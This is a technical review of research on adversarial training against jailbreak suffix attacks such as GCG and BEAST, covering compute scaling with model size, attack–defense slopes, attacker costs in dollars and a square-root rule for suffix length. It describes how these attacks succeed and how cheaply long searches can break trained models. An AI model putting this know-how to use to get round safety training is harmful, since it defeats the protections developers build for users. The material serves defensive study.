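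On Spam, the preregistered main task, all 16 runs reached the target, and the adversarial training compute they needed grew with model size as N^0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). It rose from about 4 × 10^16 FLOPs for the smallest model to 1.4 × 10^18 for the largest. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

The number of training examples needed fell with parameter count N as N^−0.42 (95% interval for the exponent −0.52 to −0.31). Across the whole range of sizes, parameter count grew about 340 times, while the examples needed fell to roughly a twelfth and the compute needed rose roughly 30 times.

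Canale ran the same analysis on three other tasks. The study made eight such estimates, one for each combination of four tasks and two kinds of training, and any of them could look favorable by chance. The wider intervals in the table account for this. Under the preregistered rule, scaling counts as helping the defender only if the entire wider interval is below 0.9.

| Task | Sizes | Exponent | 95% interval | Wider interval | Verdict |
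|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| IMDB | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 | Scaling helps |
| PasswordMatch | 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 | Scaling helps |
| WordLength | 7 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 | Undetermined |

Spam passes by only 0.01. WordLength has a lower estimate than Spam but fails because its interval is wider. Canale excluded models that were less than 90% accurate on a task before adversarial training, which removed the smallest model from IMDB and WordLength and left seven sizes for each. The same rule would exclude every model on Helpful and Harmless, the two tasks closest to judging a chatbot's behavior, because none reaches 75% accuracy on either.

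The Spam estimate doesn't change much with the target or the length of the test attack. It is 0.58 with a 5% target, 0.47 with a 20% target, and 0.50 when the test attack runs for 32 or 64 iterations. Leaving out one size at a time gives values from 0.55 to 0.66. With only two runs per size, though, individual compute figures are noisy, typically differing from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8.

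These figures leave out the compute needed to check whether a model has met the target. One full test attacks 500 inputs for 128 iterations each, a total of 64,000 iterations, while the entire 5-round training schedule uses at most 41,600. A defender who trained a large model this way would use more compute on a single full test than on the training. Each test takes the same share of pretraining compute at every Pythia size, so including it would make the total share fall less steeply as models grow.

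### Training on random suffixes misses the target

The other four estimates cover models that trained against RandomToken instead of GCG, and none gives an exponent. No model of any size got GCG's success rate down to 10% on any task, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Canale could therefore conclude only that reaching 10% by training against RandomToken takes more compute than anything in the data.

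A shortage of compute doesn't explain this, at least for the smallest models. They trained against RandomToken for up to 250 rounds, with 1,024 tries per example at the start and 2,048 at the end. If every search used all its tries, the total on 100-token inputs would be about 15 billion × N FLOPs, compared with 11 billion × N for the 60-round GCG schedule. Searches that succeeded early used less, but the two totals are similar. The examples a model trains on matter as well as the amount of compute the defender uses, and an exponent measured for one attack is weak evidence about training with another.

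### Model size or training schedule?

The most serious problem with the 0.60 estimate is that the schedule changes with model size. After five rounds, the smallest model has trained on attacks of at most 13 iterations, while the largest has trained on attacks of up to 64. If a model must train on strong attacks to withstand the 128-iteration test, small models go through many rounds, using compute in each, before they reach those attacks. Canale notes that this plausibly overstates the compute small models need, which would bias the exponent downward.

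The bias could be large enough to account for the measured saving in examples. If size made no difference to learning and every model reached the target at the same fraction of its schedule, the largest of the eight models would still need only a twelfth as many rounds as the smallest, because its schedule is a twelfth as long. That matches the measured saving. A line fitted to the compute needed at all eight sizes would then have an exponent of about 0.5, close to the measured 0.60.

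However, the data don't show the pattern across sizes that the schedule alone would produce. The four smallest models share the 60-round schedule, so if size made no difference, they would all need the same number of rounds and their exponent would be 1. Canale estimates 0.25 for these four (95% interval −0.37 to 0.87). The exponent would then drop to about 0, under the same assumption, between 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, where the number of rounds shrinks in proportion to size. Across all eight sizes, the exponent instead appears to rise with size, although this trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

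Larger models probably need fewer examples, at least between 7.6 and 124 million parameters. It is much less certain how the compute required changes with size, because the interval for the four smallest models includes both a decrease and growth almost proportional to model size. Training every size on the same schedule would give a much better answer. This would be feasible, since sixty rounds on the 2.6-billion-parameter classifier would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOPs on 100-token inputs, or 0.6% of its pretraining compute.

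### Would the trend continue in larger models?

Even a reliable exponent for small models could be too low for large ones. Canale proves that if the total compute is a sum of several power laws with different exponents, a fit to small models underestimates the compute needed for larger ones. For example, let n be a model's size relative to the smallest model, and let the compute be 100n^0.3 + n^1.2. At n = 1, the second term is only 1% of the total, and the compute grows roughly as n^0.31. At n = 10,000, the second term dominates, and the compute grows roughly as n^1.18. Adversarial training could behave this way if some weaknesses took less compute to fix as models grew while others took more. The possible rise in the Spam exponent would fit this, but it is weak evidence.

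Canale ran a second preregistered study that used the same training recipe at every size, on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It measured how much fine-tuning was needed to correct three kinds of bad answer to two-choice questions, without adversarial suffixes. The compute needed scaled with parameter count N as N^−0.05 for false answers and N^0.48 for answers showing risky dispositions, such as seeking power. For sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's stated view, the exponent was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

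Exponents below 1 can therefore appear even when the schedule doesn't change. But for false answers and risky dispositions, the exponent rose with model size. In exploratory fits with wide intervals, it was close to 1 for both at 72 billion parameters, so most of the advantage came from increasing the size of the smaller models.

The same study shows how much a model's starting error rate can affect the exponent. Larger models gave fewer false answers before any correction, so they needed a smaller reduction to reach a fixed 10% target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting error rate, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09, measured in a comparable way, to 0.57. The exponent for risky dispositions, where the starting rate barely changed with size, stayed about the same.

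Larger models may also have a head start in adversarial training. Howe and colleagues found that large and small models improve at similar rates, so larger models that start out more robust keep their advantage but don't extend it. This could explain part of the saving on IMDB, where larger classifiers are much harder to attack before adversarial training. The explanation is less convincing on Spam, where GCG initially succeeds more often against some larger classifiers than against smaller ones.

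## If both sides double their compute, who gains, and does model size change the answer?

If both sides double their compute, the attacker gains. Howe and colleagues measured this for every model size they trained adversarially. They also found that the attacker's advantage shrinks as models grow, and they suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage. That suggestion is an extrapolation to very large models, and it holds only if attacks keep needing more iterations as models get larger.

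### One curve for each model size

Howe and colleagues save a series of models during each adversarial training run and plot them on logarithmic axes in their main figure. The horizontal axis shows the defense compute used in the run up to that point, and the vertical axis shows how much compute GCG needs per input to reach a 2% success rate against the saved model. The points for each model size form a curve that rises from left to right, because more adversarial training increases the compute an attack needs.

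GCG runs in whole iterations, and its success rate is rarely exactly 2% after any of them, so the researchers interpolate. If 1.6% of attacks have succeeded after 11 iterations and 2.4% after 12, they record 11.5 iterations. On a 100-token input to a model with N parameters, 11.5 iterations take about 300,000N FLOPs.

The steepness of the curve is the attack–defense slope. If C is defense compute and A is the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate, a slope of s means that

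A ∝ C^s

At slope 1, doubling the defense compute doubles the compute an attacker needs for the same success rate, so that rate doesn't change when both sides double. Below 1, the compute an attacker needs less than doubles, so an attacker who also doubles their compute succeeds more often. Howe and colleagues find that on Spam, the curves for Pythia models of every size rise more slowly than a line of slope 1, and they conclude that attack outpaces defense across all the models they studied.

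The slopes in this table are illustrative.

| Attack–defense slope | Rise in attack cost from 1,024 times more defense compute | Extra defense compute to make attacks 10 times costlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | 256-fold | 18-fold |
| 0.5 | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.25 | 5.7-fold | 10,000-fold |

At slope 0.5, ten doublings of defense compute raise the compute an attacker needs by only five doublings. An attacker who also doubles ten times then has 32 times the compute needed for a 2% success rate. The attacker's success rate therefore rises from 2% to about 40% if the log-odds line described earlier has slope 1, or to about 10% if it has slope 0.5.

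### Why the 2% threshold matters

The attack–defense slope depends on the success rate at which it is measured. Adversarial training on Spam increases the compute an attacker needs at every success rate, but Howe and colleagues found that it also flattens the log-odds line, so extra compute helps the attacker less. As training continues, the compute needed to reach a high success rate therefore grows faster than the compute needed to reach a low one.

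For example, suppose that 1,024 times more defense compute multiplies the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate by 32, while the slope of the log-odds line falls from 1 to 0.5. Going from 2% to 50% success then takes about 2,400 times more attack compute, up from 49 times. The attack compute needed for a 50% success rate therefore rises by a factor of 32 × 49, or almost 1,600. For the same models and attacks, the attack–defense slope is 0.5 when measured at 2% success, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute, but 1.06 when measured at 50%, so the defender gains.

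An earlier version of the analysis used a 5% threshold and found that attacker and defender were roughly even on Spam for the smaller models, with a possible attacker advantage on larger ones. On IMDB, the attacker still had the advantage. Gleave described that version's overall result as proportional, meaning that twice as much adversarial training made the attacker use twice as much compute. A higher threshold would produce a difference in this direction on Spam, but other changes between the versions could also explain it.

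A low threshold is practical, because 128 iterations of GCG rarely break half the inputs of a well-trained classifier. It is also relevant to a spammer, who only needs the easiest inputs. Someone who needs an answer to one particular harmful request cares more about the compute needed for a 50% or 90% chance of success.

### How many attacks equal one defense?

A developer uses compute on the defense once, while attackers use it on each input. Dividing the defense compute by the attack compute per input gives the number of attacked inputs at which both sides have used the same amount.

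In this example, the developer of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model uses 0.001% of pretraining compute for adversarial training, after which GCG needs 50 iterations to reach a 2% success rate. The developer then uses 1,024 times as much compute for adversarial training. The attack–defense slope is 0.5. Both the slope and the iteration count are illustrative.

| | Initial defense | 1,024 times more defense |
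|---|---|---|
| Defense compute, paid once | 1.8 × 10^16 FLOPs | 1.8 × 10^19 FLOPs |
| Attack compute per input | 1.3 × 10^15 FLOPs | 4.2 × 10^16 FLOPs |
| Attacked inputs for equal totals | 14 | 440 |
| Expected successes among those inputs | 0.3 | 9 |

An attacker who tries 14 inputs against the initial defense uses as much compute as the developer did, and probably doesn't break any of them. Against the stronger defense, the attacker matches the developer's compute at 440 inputs. This break-even number rises with defense compute whenever the slope is below 1.

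The stronger defense can still be worth the compute. If attackers run separate searches on 10,000 emails, it makes them use about 4 × 10^20 FLOPs in total, 23 times what the developer used. The same searches against the initial defense would take only 1.3 × 10^19 FLOPs. A defender who faces many separate searches can therefore make attackers use far more compute than the defense required, even at slope 0.5. The comparison is much worse for the defender if attackers need only one success or can reuse one suffix on thousands of inputs.

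An attacker who can choose among many inputs must also decide how long to search on each. While success is rare, the success rate grows as κ^a, where κ is the compute per search and a is the slope of the log-odds line. The average compute per success therefore grows as κ^(1−a). When a is below 1, many short searches use less compute per success than a few long ones. Adversarial training that lowers a gives such attackers more reason to run short searches on easy inputs.

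### What the shift with model size requires

When defenders spend the same share of each model's pretraining compute, attacking a larger model takes a larger share of its pretraining compute. Howe and colleagues measure compute as a share of pretraining because larger models are worth more to both defenders and attackers. They argue that if the trend continues, sufficiently large models could take more compute to attack than to defend.

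Gleave had described the same project differently in the 2024 talk, saying that bigger models were harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, so the balance stayed about the same and still strongly favored the attacker.

On a plot in raw FLOPs, the curve can move up with model size even if larger models are no better at resisting attacks. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the defender spends the same number of FLOPs on a model ten times larger. The larger model trains on a tenth as many examples, so an attack needs about a third as many iterations. But each iteration uses ten times as many FLOPs, so the attack's total compute rises about threefold. Measuring compute as a share of pretraining compute removes this effect for Pythia.

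Howe and colleagues don't derive the condition for a defender's advantage, but it follows from simple arithmetic on their counting rules. Suppose that developers pretrain every model on 300 billion tokens, as with Pythia, and spend a fixed share f of that compute on adversarial training. For a model with N parameters, defense compute is

C = f × 1.8 × 10^12 × N

An attack that needs k iterations on a 100-token input costs

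A = k × 26,200 × N

Dividing the two gives

A / C ≈ 1.5 × 10^−8 × k / f

Model size cancels out of the ratio of attacker to defender compute. A model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to defend and ten times as much per iteration to attack, so the ratio shifts in the defender's favor only if k, the number of attack iterations, rises with model size.

If k, the number of iterations an attack needs, rises slowly with model size, models may have to grow a great deal before a single attack takes as much compute as the whole defense. With a defense share of 0.001%, the two are equal at about 690 iterations. Suppose an attack on today's model needs 50. The model must then become about 190 times larger if k grows as the square root of model size, or about 36,000 times larger if k grows as the fourth root.

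The condition is harder to meet when developers pretrain larger models on more text. A model with 100 times as many parameters and 100 times as many pretraining tokens takes 10,000 times as much compute to pretrain, so a defender who spends a fixed share of pretraining compute also spends 10,000 times as much. Each attack iteration takes only 100 times as much compute, so the ratio improves only if the attack needs more than 100 times as many iterations. The defender can train on 100 times as many examples, which at slope 0.5 raises the number of iterations tenfold. The other factor of ten has to come from the larger model being harder to break after training on the same number of examples.

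The number of iterations seems to rise with model size across the Pythia models tested, at least on some tasks. The evidence for Qwen2.5 is less clear, and nobody has measured whether the condition holds at frontier scale.

### How much of the shift comes from size itself?

Howe and colleagues observe that larger models keep their initial advantage during adversarial training but don't increase it. They also conclude that adversarial training becomes more effective as models grow. These findings can both be true, because if two models improve at the same rate, the one that starts ahead needs less training to reach any given target. But with equal rates of improvement, the ratio of attack compute to defense compute keeps improving for the defender as models grow only if each larger model starts with a bigger advantage than the last.

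On Spam, the task in the main plot, larger models have no consistent advantage before adversarial training. The shift may instead come from the start of that training, since Howe and colleagues report that larger models gain more general robustness from their first round.

The training schedule could produce some of that early gain. The largest models end their five rounds training on attacks of 64 iterations. The smallest models, after using the same share of pretraining compute, have reached only about round 14 of 60 and attacks of 21 iterations. This difference alone could place the larger models' curves higher, though nobody has tested by how much.

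Chance differences between models are another problem. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on several saved versions of Pythia models with up to about 1 billion parameters. The versions all came from the last 3% of pretraining and were then trained as classifiers and attacked. They differed widely in robustness even though they were almost the same model. These differences, together with randomness in training and attacking the classifiers, could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. These models had no adversarial training, and trends were more regular in models that did. But each Pythia size comes from a single pretraining run, so a curve that sits higher than its neighbor may be weak evidence about the effect of size.

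The same researchers also ran adversarial training for 30 rounds, and larger models appeared to level off at lower attack success rates. Testing whether small models could catch up on the same compute budget would require training them for many more rounds than large ones. The comparison changes when finding attacks is the bottleneck. For example, if human testers write the attacks, a model that learns more from each one saves human time, even if training it takes more FLOPs.

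### Errors at both ends of a curve

With 500 test inputs, each point at the 2% threshold is based on only about ten successful attacks, with a standard error of about three, or 30%. A 30% error in the success rate becomes a 30% error in the attack compute if the log-odds line has slope 1, and about 70% if it has slope 0.5. Errors of this size matter little across a hundredfold change in compute, but they can easily hide a small difference between two slopes.

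Interpolation causes a different problem for models with little or no adversarial training. If one iteration of GCG breaks 20% of inputs, interpolation puts the 2% success rate at a tenth of an iteration. No attacker can run a tenth of an iteration, so the true minimum compute is ten times the interpolated value. The plotted curve then starts too low, which makes the slope look steeper than it is.

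Robust models can cause the opposite error. If GCG doesn't reach 2% within the test's limit of 128 iterations, the interpolation procedure returns no value and the plot omits that saved model. Only the models that happened to look weakest then remain at high defense compute, so the curve appears to flatten. A fairer analysis would record that the attack needed more than 128 iterations, much as Canale did for training runs that reached their target between two tests.

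The main plot also covers only one task and one model family. Howe and colleagues drew similar plots for Pythia on IMDB and for Qwen2.5 on Spam and Harmless, but all of them concern classifiers, and the largest adversarially trained model has under 12 billion parameters. Several of these plots support their finding that the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. The prediction about much larger models extrapolates far beyond the range of sizes anyone has measured, and the part of the trend that depends on the schedule may not continue.

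### When more investment favors the defender

Attackers can have the advantage at low investment and lose it at high investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this possibility for invasions and cyberattacks. One of their measures is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that lets the attacker expect a given level of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack. They call the scaling offensive if the ratio rises as the defender invests more, and defensive if it falls.

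For adversarially trained models, this ratio is C/A, which is also the break-even number of attacked inputs. It scales as C^(1−s), so a slope below 1 means offensive scaling and a slope above 1 means defensive scaling.

Their model of software flaws shows how one can turn into the other. A program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The defender patches every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only flaws the defender missed. If each finds two, the attacker expects to have 2 × 8/10, or 1.6, usable flaws. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. At eight each it falls back to 1.6, and at ten it is zero because the defender has patched everything.

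Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- Full coverage of a weak point by the defender stops attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every weak point.
- At lower investment, the attacker can find gaps in the defender's coverage.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it gets through at any point and fails if it is stopped everywhere.

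Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If every incoming missile faces one interceptor that works 80% of the time, two of ten missiles get through, and with 100 on each side, 20 do. Doubling both sides keeps helping the attacker because the defender never closes off all the paths to the target.

A defender can't train on every suffix, so adversarial training has to teach the model something more general. If a spam classifier learned to ignore whatever follows the email, it would cover all ten-token suffixes at once, and the curve would steepen beyond slope 1 as defense compute grew. The slopes that Howe and colleagues measured show offensive scaling, but their full training schedules use at most about 0.6% of pretraining compute, so the results don't rule out steepening at higher compute. Attackers can also create new weaknesses by placing the tokens elsewhere or adding more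 of them.

The prediction that larger models will favor defenders concerns a different kind of change from doubling both sides' compute. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish technology that changes how investments translate into success from technology that only lets both sides invest more. A larger model is the first kind, because the same investments can produce a different outcome. Cheaper computation is mostly the second kind, so it helps the attacker if the slope is below 1 and the model stays the same.

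### What attackers and defenders can afford

The ratio of attack compute to defense compute is a poor target for a developer. When the slope is below 1, the ratio is most favorable to the defender when they do the least adversarial training, even though attacks then take the least compute. A developer wants attacks to take more compute than likely attackers have, and the attacker's budget may be very different from the developer's.

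A rough estimate in dollars shows how much the two sides' costs differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that chips sold at the end of 2025 provided about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, or about 9 × 10^10 FLOPs per second for 16-bit arithmetic. If a chip runs for four years at 30% of its peak speed, each dollar of its price provides about 3 × 10^18 FLOPs. Counting only the price of the chips, 128 iterations of GCG on a 100-token input to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model cost less than one cent, while adversarial training with 0.1% of that model's estimated pretraining compute costs about $130.

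The defense costs thousands of times as much as one attack, but a developer can easily pay for it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The attacker's cost is the bigger worry. Making a one-cent attack 1,000 times more expensive raises its price to $10, which would stop someone sending spam in bulk but not someone who badly wants one harmful answer. Howe and colleagues similarly note that a hundredfold increase means something very different for an attack that starts at one cent than for one that starts at $10,000. They also suggest that a defense doesn't need to make breaking a model more expensive than training an equivalent model without safeguards, because at that point the attacker has no reason to prefer breaking it.

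Since 2023, the performance that a dollar spent on AI chips buys has also grown by about 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI found a slower doubling time of about 2.5 years in an older dataset of graphics processors. The recent estimate uses purchase prices and peak speeds, so it won't exactly match what an attacker pays to rent a chip. Performance per dollar improved little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year.

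If compute per dollar grows 49% a year, the same attack costs about a seventh as much after five years. This matters most for models with openly available weights, because attackers can keep copies that the developer can no longer retrain. For new models, the developer can respond with more adversarial training. At slope 0.5, defense compute has to grow by a factor of 2.2 each year to keep the dollar cost of an attack constant. Because compute also gets cheaper for the developer, its spending on defense has to grow by 49% a year.

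Developers' training compute has grown faster than that, increasing fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Suppose developers spend a constant share of this compute on adversarial training and the attack–defense slope is 0.5. Leaving aside changes in model size, the compute needed for an attack then grows 2.2-fold a year, and its dollar cost rises by about 50%. At a slope of 0.25, cheaper chips offset the increase in compute, and the dollar cost stays flat. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore fall behind even if the slope is well below 1, provided that the slopes measured on small classifiers apply to frontier models and that attack methods don't improve.

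Attackers who use a language model to write jailbreaks face a different price trend. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, much faster than the price of raw computation. If more capable models write better attacks, these attacks could get cheaper faster than defenders make them harder by increasing their compute fivefold a year.

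## Does training on short, weak attacks hold against longer suffixes and more iterations?

The attack–defense slopes come from GCG attacks much like those in training, with ten-token suffixes found in at most 128 iterations. A real attacker can search longer for a better ten-token suffix, or use a suffix longer than any in training. Adversarial training holds up fairly well against both, but the tests with more iterations go only a little beyond training, and the tests with longer suffixes don't measure how much compute an attacker needs to succeed.

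### More iterations

Howe and colleagues train against GCG searches of up to 64 iterations, then test the models against searches of 128. Robustness carries over to the longer search at every model size. Larger Pythia models keep their initial advantage over smaller ones, while the differences between Qwen2.5 sizes are less clear.

Doubling the iterations is a mild test, though. If a 64-iteration attack succeeds on 5% of inputs, a 128-iteration attack should succeed on 9.5% if the log-odds line has slope 1, or 6.9% if it has slope 0.5. A model could pass this test and still break under a much longer search. If 128 iterations succeed on 5% of inputs and the line continues, a search 1,000 times longer would succeed on 62% at slope 0.5 and 98% at slope 1. At the chip prices used earlier, that search would cost less than $10 per input on a 7-billion-parameter model.

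The early rounds of training are a harder test, at least for small models. Attack success drops sharply over the first five rounds, and Howe and colleagues measured this drop with the 128-iteration attack too. By the end of those rounds, the smallest models have trained against searches only a tenth as long.

All of these suffixes have ten tokens, so the experiments can't show what happens when the attacker adds more.

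### A square-root rule for suffix length

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that a model only needs training on suffixes of length on the order of √M to withstand suffixes of length on the order of M. By this rule, if an attacker makes the suffix four times longer, the defender can match it by training on suffixes twice as long. They support the rule with a proof about a simplified model and with experiments on chat models.

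The simplified model is a single layer of linear attention, which is ordinary attention without its nonlinear step. Each prompt contains N worked examples followed by a new input for which the model must predict the answer. Each example has an input x, made up of d numbers, and an answer y, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are hidden and change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

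The attacker adds M examples to the end of the list and shifts each of their inputs by a distance of up to ε, choosing the shifts that maximize the model's squared error. These examples represent the suffix tokens. The limit on the shift represents the limited vocabulary, since a real attacker can't insert arbitrary numbers into a chatbot's input. The defender trains against M_train shifted examples, and the attacker later uses M_test.

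The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case error, because the worst-case error itself is too hard to analyze.
- Training starts from weights of a particular form and proceeds in infinitely small steps for an unlimited time.
- M_train and M_test grow no faster than N, the number of ordinary examples.
- The maximum shift ε grows as √d, and the variance of the inputs is bounded.

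Under these conditions, the expected worst-case error is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where O(d) means no more than some constant times d. The last term contains the two suffix lengths. M_test²/M_train⁴ is the fourth power of √M_test / M_train, so it stays the same when the training length grows as the square root of the test length.

### Where the square root comes from

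The mechanism is easiest to see when the d numbers in each input are independent and have variance 1. The trained model then estimates the hidden weights from the examples and multiplies its answer by a single number g, which sets how strongly it responds to the prompt. Fu and colleagues derive the value that training reaches. In this special case it is

1/g = 1 + (d + 1)/(N + M_train) + ε² · d · M_train² / (N + M_train)²

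Each shifted example can push the answer in proportion to g. While the suffix is short compared with the prompt, M_test shifted examples push the answer about M_test times as far as one does, so the squared error grows as M_test² · g². During training, the attack penalizes large values of g with a weight that grows as M_train². Once this penalty dominates, g falls as 1/M_train². The squared error therefore scales as M_test²/M_train⁴, where M_test is the attacker's suffix length and M_train is the length used in training.

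The table gives the results of these formulas for an illustrative case with d = 20, N = 100 and ε = √20. This value of ε allows shifts as large as a typical input. The attack terms are the parts of the error bound that come from the shifted examples. For scale, a model that always outputs zero has an error of 10 in the same units.

| Training length | Response g | Attack term, test length 25 | Attack term, test length 100 | Error with no attack, relative to always answering zero |
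|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 437 | 2,732 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 144 | 901 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 32 | 198 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.08 | 4.2 | 26 | 85% |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 94% |

The rule works here. With a training length of 10 and 25 shifted examples, the attack term is 32. If the attacker uses 100 shifted examples, doubling the training length to 20 brings the term back to about the same level, 26.

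But the last column shows that the model achieves this mostly by no longer using its prompt. By training length 20, it does little better on clean prompts than a model that always answers zero. The same would happen with other numbers, because the error falls as 1/M_train⁴ only when the penalty dominates, and g is then small. The bound can't show that the trained model is better than one that always answers zero, because it always includes a constant at least four times that model's error.

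Fu and colleagues note that they train chat models with a separate term that preserves performance on ordinary requests, while the linear model has no such term. They argue that this difference matters little because they are studying robustness. It matters a great deal to developers, because a chatbot that ignores its prompt is useless even though it is safe.

The factor of N² also limits where the rule applies. To keep the last term of the bound constant, M_train has to grow as √(N · M_test). If prompt length is fixed, M_train only has to grow with the square root of M_test. If prompts and suffixes grow together, M_train has to grow in proportion to M_test, and there is no saving. A typical jailbreak test also fits poorly with the assumption that suffixes aren't much longer than prompts, because a one-sentence request is much shorter than a 120-token suffix. The case for the rule in chatbots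 therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

### Tests on chat models

Fu and colleagues trained five open chat models: Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a separate copy of each model for each of six suffix lengths (5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens). Each training step used 8 harmful requests with GCG suffixes, paired with refusals, and 56 ordinary requests with normal answers. After 125 steps, they attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens.

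The setup differs from the classifier experiments in several ways.

| | Howe and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Classifiers, 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters | Chat models, 7 to 13 billion parameters |
| Suffix length in training | 10 | 5 to 50 |
| Suffix length in testing | 10 | 5 to 120 |
| GCG iterations in training | 8, rising to 64 | 150 |
| GCG iterations in testing | Up to 128 | 500 |
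| Candidates per iteration | 128 | 64 |
| A successful attack | The model gives the wrong label | A judge model finds at least one of ten replies harmful |

The chat tests therefore combine longer suffixes with searches that run more than three times as long as those in training. An attack also counts as successful if any of ten replies is harmful, which makes the test stricter than one that samples a single reply.

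Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120-token suffixes. The suffix attacks in the study were GCG, BEAST, AmpleGCG (a model trained to generate suffixes), a version of AutoDAN designed to produce readable text, and GCQ, which searches by querying the target model. The other two attacks, PAIR and DeepInception, don't add a suffix.

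The most detailed figures for different lengths are for Vicuna-13B, a larger model that Fu and colleagues trained as a check. These are GCG's success rates on 100 harmful requests:

| Suffix length in testing | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Trained on 5 tokens | 11% | 19% | 30% | 53% | 55% | 67% | 70% | 68% |
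| Trained on 20 tokens | 12% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 7% |

A model trained on 5-token suffixes resists attacks of that length but loses most of its protection as the suffix grows. Longer suffixes don't help the attacker against a model trained on 20-token suffixes. For a 120-token attack, the rule's ratio √M_test / M_train is √120/5 = 2.19 against the first model and √120/20 = 0.55 against the second.

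After training on 20-token suffixes, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B also show no steady rise in GCG's success rate as the attack suffixes get longer. GCG succeeds on 6% to 11% of requests against Mistral and 1% to 8% against Llama.

Adversarial training also makes the models somewhat less useful. Fu and colleagues had another language model compare the trained models' answers to ordinary requests with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Adversarial training lowered the scores, but the trained models still won close to or more than half of the comparisons. They therefore avoid the extreme behavior of the linear model, which almost stops responding to its prompt. But Davinci003 is a weak baseline, and a model could match it and still have lost enough quality for users to notice.

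### Is it really a square root?

Fu and colleagues tested the rule by correlating attack success with √M_test / M_train. Each correlation for the five main models covers 48 combinations of training and test length. All the models in this table were trained against GCG.

| Model | Correlation, GCG attack | Correlation, BEAST attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.29 |
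| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.58 |

For models trained against GCG, the correlations are high when the test attack is also GCG and much weaker when it is BEAST, although the training still kept BEAST's success rate at or below 50%. The rule also held when Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B against BEAST instead, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.88 between the ratio and GCG's success rate. Training on 30-token BEAST suffixes reduced attack success from nearly 100% to around 20%.

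The reported p-values, as low as 10^−21, overstate the strength of the evidence. They are calculated as if a model's 48 results were independent, but those results come from only six trained copies, each tested at eight lengths. If one copy is unusually robust, all eight of its results shift together.

A high correlation is also weak evidence for a particular exponent, because any quantity that rises with the attacker's length and falls with the defender's will correlate with attack success. For the 16 results from the two trained Vicuna-13B models, the correlation is 0.97 with √M_test / M_train, about 0.95 if a fourth root replaces the square root, and 0.90 with no root.

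Comparing individual results is more informative. If only the ratio M_test / M_train mattered, an 80-token attack on the model trained on 20 tokens should do as well as a 20-token attack on the model trained on 5. The success rates are 6% and 30%, so training length matters more than this ratio implies. Under the square-root rule, the same 80-token attack should match a 5-token attack on the model trained on 5, since √M_test / M_train is 0.45 for both. The rates are 6% and 11%, and with 100 requests, chance could easily explain the difference. But a fourth-root rule would also fit, because success against the model trained on 20 tokens is low at every attack length.

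The exact exponent may not matter much to a defender. Training on suffixes of moderate length protects against suffixes several times longer, but training on very short ones doesn't. The exponent matters more for attacks with thousands of tokens, where a square root and a fourth root give very different predictions. A 12,000-token suffix is 100 times as long as the longest one tested, so the square-root rule would require training on suffixes ten times as long.

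### From suffix length to compute

Compute per iteration grows more slowly than suffix length because the model also processes the rest of the text. If the request, chat formatting and target reply take up 80 tokens, a 20-token suffix brings the total to 100 and a 120-token suffix brings it to 200. Making the suffix six times longer therefore only doubles the compute per iteration.

On the same assumption, training on short suffixes saves the defender less compute than the square root suggests. The recipe attacks 1,000 examples with 150 GCG iterations each. If every search starts afresh, this takes about 2 billion × N FLOPs with 20-token suffixes, where N is now the number of model parameters. With 120-token suffixes and the same number of iterations, it would take twice as much. Fu and colleagues say short suffixes also save GPU memory and training time. A longer suffix may also need more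 iterations before it is strong enough to be useful in training.

Training on 20-token suffixes instead of 5-token ones adds only 18% to the defender's search compute. For Vicuna-13B, this change goes with a drop in the success rate of 120-token attacks from 68% to 7%.

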